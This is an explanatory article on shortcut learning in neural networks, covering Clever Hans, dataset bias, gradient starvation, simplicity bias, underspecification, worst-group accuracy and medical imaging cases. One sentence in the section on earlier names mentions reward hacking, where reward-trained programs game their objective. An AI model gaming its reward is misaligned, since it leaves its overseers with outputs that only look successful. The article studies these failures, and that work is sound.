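# Shortcut learning in neural networks and whether cross-modal training objectives can reduce it

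## What is a shortcut?

Shortcut learning is the tendency of neural networks to solve a task using a cue that merely accompanies the right answer in their training data. In the standard example, most photographs of cows show them on grass, so a network can get most cow pictures right by detecting grass, but it then fails on a cow that stands somewhere else. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave photographs of cows to a commercial image tagger. Its top label for a cow on an alpine pasture was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For two pictures of cows at the seaside, "cow" was not among its five most confident labels, although one list did include "mammal". A network may also make the opposite error and label a green hillside with no animal on it as a herd of grazing sheep.

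Beery and her co-authors also measured the effect, using images from camera traps (cameras that fire when an animal passes) at twenty places in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on images from ten of these places, then tested it both there and at nine new ones. The classifier mislabelled 19.06% of animal images at the familiar places and 41.04% at the new ones, though the overall mix of species was similar. When they cropped each image to the animal, the error rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%. Errors were still more than twice as common at the new places, so the wider scenery was probably only part of the cause.

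### Networks, losses and tests

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Developers do not write the rule that it follows. They start from random parameters and feed in examples, such as photographs with the right label attached. A loss function turns the network's errors into a number, and an optimiser changes the parameters in small steps so that this number falls. For $n$ examples with inputs $x_i$ and right answers $y_i$, the training loss is usually an average:

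$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ is the penalty for one answer. The average depends only on the answers, so a network that outputs "cow" because of the animal's outline has the same loss as one that does so because of the grass, as long as their outputs agree. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) points out that this way of training does not account for the misleading attribute, and that a network will favour that attribute if it correlates strongly with the label and is easier to learn.

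An encoder is the part of a network that turns an input into a list of numbers, called a representation, which later parts use to compute the answer. Developers often train an encoder on a large general collection of data and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower dataset. A modality is a kind of input, such as image, text or sound. A cross-modal objective is a loss computed from paired data of two modalities, such as photographs and their captions. Finding out whether these losses make networks rely less on cues such as grass requires a definition of a shortcut that experimenters can test.

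Researchers usually split their data at random, train a model on one part and test it on the other. This test is in-distribution because both parts come from the same source. An out-of-distribution test uses data that differ systematically from the training data, such as photos of cows on beaches when the training photos show cows on grass.

### Four nested sets of rules

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that passes an in-distribution test but fails an out-of-distribution one. A decision rule is a mapping from inputs to answers, and every trained network implements one. These rules form nested sets. The largest contains all possible rules, most of them useless. Inside it are the rules that give the right answers on the training data, and inside that set are the rules that also pass an in-distribution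 test. The innermost set is the intended solution, which also works on out-of-distribution data.

Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a small network trained to tell pictures of stars and moons apart. In the training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons are also smaller than the stars. A network of three fully connected layers (each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer) classifies new images of this kind well. When Geirhos and colleagues tested it on images where position no longer indicated the class, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing. The network had learned to classify the objects by their position rather than their shape.

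At least three rules would have passed the first test: shape, location and the number of white pixels. The table lists them with two rules that fail earlier.

| Rule for choosing "star" or "moon" | Right on the training images | Right on new images of the same kind | Right when position and size vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Star" whenever there is a white pixel | no | no | no |
| Recall of each training image | yes | no | no |
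| Location of the object | yes | yes | no |
| Number of white pixels | yes | yes | no |
| Shape of the object | yes | yes | yes |

The location rule is not especially simple for a person, because only the combination of vertical and horizontal position predicts the class in these images. A person would probably notice the shapes first. Training is biased towards rules that are simple for the network, which may not be simple for a person, and this bias is one reason why shortcuts arise.

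The second row of the table is overfitting. An overfitted network has learned peculiarities of its particular training examples, so it does well on those examples and badly on new ones from the same source. Testing on more data from that source will expose overfitting but not a shortcut, because the shortcut feature is present in that data too and raises the score there as well. *Current cancer driver variant predictors learn to recognize driver genes*, a paper on software meant to pick out the mutations that drive cancer, argues that the problem in its field is "not one of overfitting" and that a properly trained model can still exploit confounders to look better on the training and test sets than it is. Some authors use the term more loosely and describe reliance on a shortcut as overfitting to a dataset.

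### Why the data do not settle what was intended

Nothing in the star-and-moon images marks shape as the right property. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) notes that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which of them the optimiser finds. A million more images from the same source would not help, because every new star would also be at the top right or bottom left. Adding a few stars at the top left would contradict the location rule, but someone would first have to know that location is a risk, and the network could still tell stars from moons by counting pixels.

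No rule holds under every change of data. A rule based on shape would also fail on a test set that labeled stars "moon". Bell and Wang draw an analogy with the no-free-lunch theorems, according to which no learning method is best on all problems. If a correlation had to hold under all possible distributions, they argue, every correlation would count as spurious. The definition of a shortcut must therefore be limited to changes that should not matter, and people decide which changes those are. Geirhos and colleagues accept this, writing that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder", though humans often have clear expectations.

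Attempts at a formal definition run into the same difficulty. Ye and colleagues define a spurious correlation as the association between a class and an attribute that is "non-predictive" of the class. Yet the attribute has to predict the class in the training set, or no network would pick it up, so somebody must have already judged that this kind of prediction does not count. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) finds that the field still has no unified formal definition. It proposes a comparative one, in which a model's shortcut bias is half the difference between its scores for two features. This is useful in experiments, but the experimenter still chooses which feature is the core one (the property that the intended solution uses, such as the animal's shape) and which is the shortcut feature, also called a spurious feature.

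Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers to see how researchers make this choice. They found four kinds of justification, and a paper could use more than one. In 126 papers, researchers judged a correlation by whether it should generalise to unseen data, in 104 by its relevance to the task, in 80 by whether it avoided harm, and in 53 by whether a human would use the same cue. Only 12 papers used a causal definition, although in statistics a spurious correlation means a non-causal one.

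These standards can disagree. The peak brightness of the night and the range of the tides correlate because both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, so a statistician would call the correlation spurious, but it is stable and could predict tides quite well. Relevance can also depend on an arbitrary list of labels. One picture in ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, shows an angler holding up a tench. The fish's pixels count as the object and the man's as background only because the collection has a class for "tench" and none for "angler". *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for spurious correlations, acknowledges that people use context too, and counts reliance on a background as harmful once the background alone is enough to produce the label when the object is absent. That criterion is workable for experiments on images, but it leaves out less extreme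 failures, such as missing a cow in unfamiliar surroundings.

So no experiment can show that a network is free of shortcuts in general, only that it relies less on a specified feature when the data change in a specified way.

### Earlier names for the problem

The idea is much older than neural networks. In the early 1900s, a horse named Hans appeared to do arithmetic, read and recognise musical tones, answering by tapping a hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed in these abilities. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested Hans under varied conditions and reported the results in *Clever Hans*. When the questioner knew the answer, 90 to 100% of the horse's responses were correct, compared with at most 10% when the questioner did not. With large blinders on, Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and 6% of the 35 in which he could not. He was responding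 to head movements. Questioners leaned forward slightly after posing a problem, which started the tapping, and jerked their heads up very slightly when he reached the right number, which stopped it. Most did not know they were doing this. According to Pfungst, anyone who knew the signals could use them to control the horse's responses.

Pfungst's method was in effect an out-of-distribution test. He separated the cue from the right answer and observed which of the two the horse followed. His account also shows how a partly effective control can mislead. An earlier series used smaller blinders, and in 39 of its 108 trials the investigators could not tell whether Hans had looked over the edge. He answered correctly in 72% of those. If the investigators had counted the doubtful trials as "unseen", as von Osten did, more than half of the supposedly blind answers would have been correct, and the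 horse would have seemed to need no visual signal.

Geirhos and colleagues tell a similar story about rats that ran a maze apparently by telling its colours apart, which was surprising because rats have very poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for odour. The source is a personal communication from the early 1990s, confirmed by e-mail in 2019, so the story is better as an illustration than as evidence.

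A close parallel in machine learning also involves horses. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, examined two image classifiers with excellent test scores on a standard dataset of 9,963 photographs. They used a technique that divides a classifier's output among the input pixels to map which ones mattered. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag in the lower left corner naming the source, and the maps showed that the first classifier, an older type, relied on it. Removing the tag greatly weakened the answer "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". The second classifier, a fine-tuned neural network, relied on the horse and rider, and removing the tag made almost no difference to it. But it recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the image borders,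 which was plain blue when the picture was mostly sky. The investigators had not thought to look for this shortcut and missed it when they first inspected the maps.

Computer vision researchers knew the problem as dataset bias. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained a classifier to guess which of twelve image collections a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. They also trained car recognisers on one collection and tested them on others. The average score (average precision, out of 100) fell from 53.4 on the collection they were trained on to 27.5 on the others. Most of the collections came from the internet, but they differed in which pictures their makers selected, how photographers framed them, how annotators used the labels, and which pictures served as examples of "not a car".

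Larger collections have not removed such differences. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated the guessing game with three huge web collections and a modern network, which identified the source of unseen pictures 84.7% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. As a control, Liu and He drew several sham "datasets" from a single collection, and the network learned no pattern that carried over to new pictures. They also trained an encoder without source labels, froze it, and trained a linear classifier on its representations. The classifier identified the source with 78% accuracy. These results establish that the cues exist and that networks represent them. Whether a network trained to recognise objects would base its answers on them has to be measured separately.

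Other fields use other names for the same pattern. *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research* borrows the term "horse" for any system that appears to solve a problem but is not solving it. Similar behaviour in programs trained to earn a reward is called reward hacking. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review from January 2026, lists cases in medical imaging, language models and sensor networks.

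### What determines the rule a network learns

If many rules fit the data, something else must determine which one the network learns. According to Geirhos and colleagues, four components of a learning system together make some solutions easier to learn than others: the architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimisation.

The architecture, or layout of the network, can rule out a shortcut. In the star-and-moon example, a convolutional network could not have taken the location shortcut because it applies the same small filter at every position in the image. Shortcuts originate in the training data. Adding more data seldom removes them, but changing the data can block a particular one, for instance by giving objects misleading textures so that texture no longer predicts the class. The optimiser also matters because its usual forms favour simple functions. Large optimiser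 steps favour simple patterns that many examples share, while small steps make it easier to learn complex patterns and to memorise.

Of the four components, cross-modal training sets out to change the loss function. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right class. If grass alone lets the network give "cow" a probability of 0.99, the loss on that picture is already down to about 0.01, and learning about the animal can reduce it very little. Geirhos and colleagues cite work in which a modified loss forced a network to use all the available information, and other work in which additional loss terms, computed from extra information about the training data, separated intended features from shortcut features. The loss therefore has some influence, but how much it has alone is harder to say, because the four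 components interact in ways that researchers understood poorly in 2020 except in simple cases. Cross-modal training makes the effect of the loss harder to isolate, because a network that learns to match photographs with captions has new data as well as a new loss, and any gain in robustness could come from either.

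## Why does training favour shortcuts?

A network trained on images of cows on grass could learn to recognise the animal, the grass or both. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann et al., 2023) distinguishes two properties of a feature that affect whether a network learns it. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data. Availability is how easily the network can extract the feature from the input. Backgrounds and textures are highly available because they cover much of the image. A feature is less available if the network has to undo several nonlinear transformations to recover it.

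Hermann and colleagues generated artificial data in which they could set how predictive and how available a feature was separately. A core value gave the right label 90% of the time, and a shortcut value did so no more often. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying its contribution to the input. They compared each trained network with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data, which also uses the shortcut to some extent. When both values were equally predictive, the networks relied on the larger one more than the optimal classifier did. With enough amplification, they did so even when it was less predictive, such as when it was right 85% of the time and 64 times as large. In pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied too much on the circle when the circle was four times the size of the square, even if the square's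 colour predicted the label better.

### A worked example with two features

Logistic regression is a classifier simple enough to follow by hand. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1. The core feature $x_c$ is always $0.2y$, so it is perfectly predictive but small. The shortcut feature $x_s$ equals $y$ in 95% of cases and $-y$ in the other 5%, the exceptions. The model computes $f = w_c x_c + w_s x_s$ and answers +1 if $f$ is positive. Its loss on one example is $\log(1+e^{-yf})$. If both weights start at zero, the first gradients are

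$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_c} = -\tfrac{1}{2}(0.2) = -0.1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_s} = -\tfrac{1}{2}(0.95-0.05) = -0.45$$

After one step of size 1, the core feature's weight is 0.1 and the shortcut's is 0.45. The core feature then adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to the output and the shortcut adds 0.45, which is 22.5 times as much. The difference in size contributes a factor of 25 to that ratio, and the difference in predictivity contributes a factor of 0.9. Size counts twice because a larger feature receives a larger gradient and also has more effect on the output for a given weight.

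The model is now right on 95% of the examples, and it gets every exception wrong. With steps of size 1, this remains true for roughly 600 steps, until the core feature's contribution overtakes the shortcut's.

If training continues, the weights keep growing, but their ratio approaches that of the maximum-margin solution. This is the pair of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every training example an output of at least 1 with the correct sign. Ordinary examples require $0.2w_c + w_s \ge 1$ and exceptions require $0.2w_c - w_s \ge 1$. Any nonzero shortcut weight makes one of these conditions harder to meet, so the solution is a core weight $w_c$ of 5 and a shortcut weight $w_s$ of 0.

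If the data contain no exceptions, only the first condition remains. The smallest weights that meet it are proportional to the sizes of the features, about 0.19 and 0.96. A model with these weights fails whenever the two features conflict, and further training does not help, because the ratio of the weights stays the same from the first step onwards.

| Stage of training | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Output on an ordinary example ($y=+1$) | Output on an exception ($y=+1$) |
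|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one step | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.47 | −0.43 |
| After about 600 steps | 9 | 1.8 | 3.6 | about 0 |
| Maximum margin, 5% exceptions | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum margin, no exceptions | 0.19 | 0.96 | 1 | −0.92 |

### Gradient starvation

The 600 steps arise because, under this loss, each example affects the weights in proportion to the probability the model still gives to the wrong answer. In the worked example, the shortcut weight passes 2.5 within a few dozen steps. By then the model is confident about the ordinary examples, and the gradient on the core weight has fallen to about a fifth of its initial value. Almost half of the remaining gradient comes from the exceptions, although they make up only a twentieth of the data.

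*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name gradient starvation for this effect. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave it a formal definition. They assign each feature a strength $s$, which depends on the data and on the network at the start of training, and a response $z^*$, which is how much the trained network's output depends on the feature. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

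$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0$$

so that making the first feature stronger leaves the network less responsive to the second. They prove that this happens under cross-entropy loss when the two features have unequal strengths and some examples contain both. The proof covers very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models, and two weakly coupled features.

In their simplest experiment, Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units on points in a plane, arranged in two interlocking crescents. The network learned a curved boundary between them. When the researchers moved the crescents slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network learned the straight line and ignored the points' vertical position. Longer training, a different optimiser and the usual methods against overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

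They also tested a remedy, which penalises large outputs so that the network cannot become very confident from one feature alone. The task was to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, with colours that matched the label in 80 to 90% of training images and 10% of test images. Ordinary training reached 23.7% accuracy on the test images, and the penalty raised this to 68.4%. The penalised network had still learned the colour, since it scored 9.4% on blank coloured images, the same as the ordinary network. But it was less confident, so the digit's shape could outweigh the colour when both were present. This supports the proposed mechanism, although the experimenters tuned the penalty using the test images. A quarter of the task's labels are also deliberately wrong, so shape can be right at most 75% of the time, and colour is the better predictor in training.

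### Simplicity bias

The shortcut in the worked example was more available because it was larger, but a feature can also be more available because it requires a simpler rule. Researchers call training's preference for simple rules simplicity bias, and have often cited it to explain why neural networks do well on new data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) looked for its drawbacks in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. A linear feature needs one piece, while a feature on which the two classes alternate in five bands needs four.

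Shah and colleagues trained several kinds of network on data with one linear feature and many banded ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To test which features the networks used, they shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which breaks its link with the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced performance to chance, but shuffling all the banded features at once had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. When the linear feature was removed, the networks reached 100% accuracy with the banded ones, so they were able to learn them. On pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, four standard image networks used only the digit, though one could reach 95.4% from the photographs alone.

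The bias persisted even when the simple feature was the worse predictor. When a linear feature was right 95% of the time and banded features were always right, the networks still relied on the linear feature and scored about 95% on new data. An extensive search over optimiser settings did not change this. Averaging the outputs of several separately trained networks did not help either, because they all ignored the banded features.

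These features are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the result extends to natural data. They do prove a version of it for networks with one hidden layer, and *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general definition and proof for such networks. Simplicity bias can also cause harm without an obvious shortcut. According to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), a network can do worse on one group than on another in balanced data simply because that group's examples are more complex for it.

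### Linear models and hidden layers

The linear model in the worked example relies heavily on the more available feature. But Hermann and colleagues found that linear networks were relatively unbiased and that a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to create a bias.

Both results can be true because the data differ. In Hermann and colleagues' data, both features are noisy, so no straight boundary classifies every example correctly and the loss has a single lowest point. A linear model that reaches this point makes the same predictions whatever the scale of its features, because a feature that is twice as large gets half the weight. In the worked example, scale matters early in training, before the model nears its limit. If there are no exceptions, scale matters permanently, because many rules then fit the data perfectly and the maximum-margin solution among them depends on scale.

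Their theorem about linear networks is also consistent with the ratio of 22.5. It approximates a very wide network as a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, and concerns whether rescaling a feature changes the shape of the learned function. Under this approximation, a linear network can learn only one function, which weights each input by its average value in the positive class. In the worked example, those averages would be 0.2 for the core feature and 0.9 for the shortcut. The first gradient step produces weights in the same proportion. So "unbiased" in the theorem does not mean that both features contribute equally to the output.

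For a hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, the direction of the bias is the sign of

$$(a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2)(a_1 - a_2)$$

where $a$ is the scale of a feature and $\mu$ increases with its predictivity. A positive sign means a bias towards the more available feature, and the sign is always positive if the two features are equally predictive and differ in scale. This derivation relies on several approximations, and the bias appears only in the ninth derivative of the quantity that Hermann and colleagues use to measure it. Their experiments are stronger evidence. In them, nonlinear units increased the bias and so did additional layers.

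### Memorised exceptions

In the worked example, long training removed the shortcut because the model had no other way to get the exceptions right. A large network can memorise the exceptions and keep the shortcut.

Suppose the training set now contains 100 examples, five of them exceptions, and each has a private feature that equals 1 for that example and 0 for all others. In the maximum-margin solution, the core feature now contributes 0.44 to the output and the shortcut 0.50. The model classifies every training example correctly because the private features correct the output for the five exceptions. A new exception has no trained private feature, so its output is 0.44 − 0.50 = −0.06, which is wrong. The five private weights add less to the sum of squares than the large core weight that would otherwise be necessary.

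Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, start from the same puzzle. They reduce the problem of cows and camels on grass and sand to four points and observe that a maximum-margin classifier does not need the background. They then show that on richer data it uses the background anyway. In their experiment, the images of digits were enough to separate the classes perfectly, but the classifier's accuracy on reversed backgrounds fell steadily as the correlation between background and class in training became stronger. They identify two causes. The geometric cause is present even in the maximum-margin limit, as with the private features. The statistical cause arises when training stops before that limit, as in the first 600 steps of the worked example.

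Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, explain the geometric cause as a cost of memorising. Their core feature is noisy, so a model that relies on it must memorise a fixed share of all $n$ training examples. A model that relies on a cleaner shortcut only has to memorise the $n_{\min}$ exceptions. They prove bounds on the sum of squared weights for the two kinds of model:

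$$\|w_{\text{shortcut}}\|^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \|w_{\text{core}}\|^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2}$$

Here the $\gamma$ terms are constants and $\sigma^2$ is the size of the noise that the model can use to memorise. If exceptions are rare enough, the shortcut requires smaller weights, so training that minimises the weights will lead to it.

Sagawa and colleagues also varied the size of real networks. They trained the networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which few of the blond people are men. They weighted the examples so that each combination of hair colour and gender counted equally in the loss. The smallest network had an error rate of 25.6% on its worst combination. Large networks that made no training errors had error rates above 60% on theirs, although their average accuracy was better. Without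 the weighting, networks of every size did badly on their worst combination, so using a small network does not solve the problem by itself.

Shah and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their networks were right on 98 to nearly 100% of the training examples but only about 95% of new ones, the same accuracy as using the simple feature alone.

### Underspecification

Simplicity and scale make a model more likely to learn some rules than others, but several rules may still do equally well in-distribution. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with about the same in-distribution score. Which model the developers get then depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed (the number that sets the starting parameters and the order of the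 examples).

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases where the intended solution conflicts with in-distribution accuracy. For example, doctors sometimes mark suspicious skin lesions with ink before photographing them. The ink reflects their judgement, which may draw on information missing from the photograph, so the most accurate model for such data has to use the ink. Where the core features are sufficient, as in most object recognition, there is no such conflict, and the intended solution could score as well as a shortcut.

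In one experiment, 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, were trained on ImageNet with only the random seed changed. Their accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor guide to its accuracy on the altered ones.

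D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model from Google, to judge how similar two sentences are. The versions were about equally accurate, but here too they differed in their use of a shortcut, in this case associating professions with women or men. The correlation between these associations and actual employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Comparing two training objectives therefore requires several runs of each, because two single runs could differ this much by chance.

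### Do more data or larger models remove the problem?

More data can help, depending on what they contain. In the version of the worked example with private features, a sample of 1,000 with the same 5% of exceptions contains too many exceptions for training to favour memorising them. The core feature then contributes 0.88 and the shortcut 0.10, and the model classifies new exceptions correctly. This improvement depends on a core feature without noise. With Sagawa and colleagues' noisy core feature, the disadvantage of relying on it also grows with the sample, so more data of the same composition may not change the result. On CelebA, they did better by discarding data. When they kept only 3.4% of the training images, so that all combinations were equally common, a large network's error on the worst combination was 15.1%.

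*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between a model's reliance on a spurious feature and its in-distribution test loss, so some reliance can lower that loss. If so, training on a larger sample from the same source would still favour that reliance.

Larger models trained on more data usually do better on difficult test sets. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a bigger network pretrained on 300 million images. It scored 55.5% on the pixelated images, where ResNet-50 scored 19.7%, and 52.0% on photographs of objects in unusual settings, where ResNet-50 scored 25.9%. But when copies of the bigger network differed only in the randomness of their fine-tuning, their scores still varied far more on these tests than on ordinary images. On images with reduced contrast, their scores varied more than those of the ResNet-50 copies.

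A network that can learn the core feature may still not use it. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, trained a linear classifier and a 56-layer network on digits whose colours revealed the answer. The large network scored 99.9% on coloured test digits, only 2.9 points more than the linear classifier. On ordinary digits, the large network scored 38.4%. Dagaev and colleagues suggest that when a very simple model does almost as well as a large one, this is a warning sign that the data may contain a shortcut.

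Researchers were still developing new methods to address the problem in 2026. In *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) write that deep models "often rely on spurious correlations". They keep the trained encoder fixed and retrain only the last layer, on the premise that the encoder often retains enough of the core features even when the classifier relies on a shortcut. They report improvements for underrepresented groups on seven benchmarks in vision, language, speech and medical imaging, which indicates that ordinary training left room for improvement on these tasks. However, they did not directly test the claim about scale, which would require varying the amount of data or the size of the model while holding the shortcut constant.

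## How is reliance on shortcuts measured, and what does it cost?

When researchers report progress against a shortcut, such as the gains for underrepresented groups from retraining only the last layer, they often measure it by worst-group accuracy. They sort the test images into groups, one for each combination of class and shortcut feature, compute the accuracy on each group and report the lowest. For a network $f$ and a set of groups $G$:

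$$\text{worst-group accuracy}(f)=\min_{g\in G}\ \text{accuracy}_g(f)$$

### Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds

The usual example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Koh and two co-authors introduced in 2020. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes of land or water. The network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of the training images show the bird on the matching background. The table gives the four groups in the training set and the accuracy of two crude rules.

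| Group | Training images | "Waterbird" if the background is water | Always "landbird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 100% | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 0% | 100% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 0% | 0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 100% | 0% |
| All images | 4,795 | 95.0% | 76.8% |

The background rule classifies 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 images correctly without using the bird. Its average accuracy of 95.0% would look excellent in an in-distribution test, but its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

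The other rule never uses the background, and its worst-group accuracy is also 0%. Only 23% of the birds are waterbirds, so a network can also do badly on the smallest group by favouring landbirds. Comparing two groups of the same class helps to separate these causes. A network that relies on the background does worse on waterbirds on land than on waterbirds on water, while one that only favours landbirds does equally badly on both.

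Average accuracy can also mislead because it depends on the proportion of each group in the test set. In the Waterbirds test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so predicting the bird from the background alone gives only 50% accuracy. For a figure comparable to in-distribution accuracy, researchers often weight the accuracy on each of the four groups by that group's share of the training set.

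Small groups make the measure noisy. If a network is right on 80% of the images in a group, its score on a sample of 100 has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The lowest of several noisy scores is also, on average, below the lowest true accuracy. Someone also has to label the shortcut feature in every test image, which limits the measure to shortcuts that researchers already suspect.

### Effective robustness

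Many test sets have no such labels. Researchers can still compare accuracy on ordinary data with accuracy on data that differ, but a model that is better at the first is usually better at the second too. The large pretrained network that beat ResNet-50 on pixelated images may owe part of its lead to being better at recognising objects in general. Effective robustness is meant to take this part out:

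$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{out}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}(f)\big)$$

The function $\beta$ gives the out-of-distribution accuracy to expect from an ordinary model with the same in-distribution accuracy. Researchers estimate it by testing a set of baseline models on both kinds of data and fitting a line through the results. They usually convert each accuracy $p$ to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ first, because the relation is closer to linear on that scale.

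Suppose the line predicts 50% out-of-distribution accuracy for a model that scores 75% in-distribution, and 65% for one that scores 85%. A model that scores 75% in-distribution and 58% out-of-distribution then has an effective robustness of +8 points. A model that scores 85% and 62% has an effective robustness of −3 points, but a user would probably prefer it because it makes fewer errors on both tests. Effective robustness is more useful for judging whether a training method changed how a model generalises.

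The result depends on which baseline models are used to fit the line and on which test counts as in-distribution. The robustness claims for OpenAI's CLIP models, which match images with captions, rest largely on this measure, with ImageNet as the in-distribution test. But CLIP's training data came from the wider web, and a model whose training data resembles ImageNet less will have a lower $\text{acc}_{\text{in}}$ and so look more robust. A positive value also does not show which features the model uses.

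### Planted cues and missing inputs

Experimenters can test whether a network relies on a particular cue by adding it to the training images, as in the coloured digits and the star-and-moon images. They then test the network on images where the cue agrees with the right answer, conflicts with it or is absent, and compare the results with those of a control network trained on the same images without the cue. They also know exactly how well the cue predicts the label, and can vary this to see whether the network's reliance on the cue changes with it.

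Planted cues tend to be conspicuous, so a method that suppresses a coloured background may not work on subtler cues. A method can also raise accuracy without preventing the network from learning the cue. For instance, the penalty against gradient starvation raised accuracy on digits with misleading colours, although the network had still learned the colour.

Another check removes the relevant input. If a model scores well above chance when it sees only the backgrounds of images, or only the questions from a test about pictures, the data contain a shortcut. Language models can answer many questions in image benchmarks without the images. The check is easy to run and needs no access to a network's internals, but it doesn't show whether a model that receives the full input uses the same shortcut.

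Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) combined several of these checks in a study of pneumonia detection. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai in New York, and Indiana University. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. The researchers trained a network on X-rays from both and measured its AUC, the probability that it scores a random patient with pneumonia higher than a random patient without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. The network reached 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

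Zech and colleagues then scored a rule that used only which of the two hospitals an X-ray came from. Its AUC was 0.861, so most of the network's apparent skill could be matched without any information about the lungs. Networks trained to recognise the hospital were right on more than 99.9% of the X-rays, so the cue was present and easy to learn. A further experiment indicated that the pneumonia networks used it. When the researchers selected training images so that pneumonia was ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the networks did better on new X-rays from those hospitals than networks trained with equal rates. The advantage did not carry over to Indiana. The size of the drop there is uncertain (the 95% interval for the AUC of 0.815 is 0.745 to 0.885) because only about 1% of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia.

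### Cancer biomarkers

Shortcuts in medical data can also be biological. Some networks predict a tumour's molecular features, or biomarkers, from microscope images, which would be quicker and cheaper than a laboratory test. A team led by Fayyaz Minhas tested leading methods of this kind on more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* summarises the study, which was published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*. For example, mutations in the gene BRAF often occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in short repeated stretches of DNA, so a network can learn to predict a BRAF mutation from a combination of cues that includes signs of MSI.

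The team tested for this by stratifying, or scoring the networks only among patients who are alike in the suspected cue. In an invented example, 20 of 100 tumours have MSI, and BRAF is mutated in 12 of those 20 and in 4 of the other 80. A rule that predicts a mutation only when MSI is present is right for 88 tumours, 12 with MSI and 76 without. Scoring the rule only among the 20 with MSI shows that it gives them all the same answer and cannot separate the 12 patients who have the mutation from the 8 who don't.

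In the real data, accuracy fell substantially within such subgroups, for instance when the researchers looked only at tumours with MSI or only at high-grade breast cancers. The researchers also used grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tumour looks, as a baseline. According to the University of Warwick, the networks scored just over 80% on certain prediction tasks, and grade alone scored around 75%. One problem is that the networks add little to what pathologists already record. Patients could also receive an unsuitable therapy if doctors used the network's answer in place of the molecular test.

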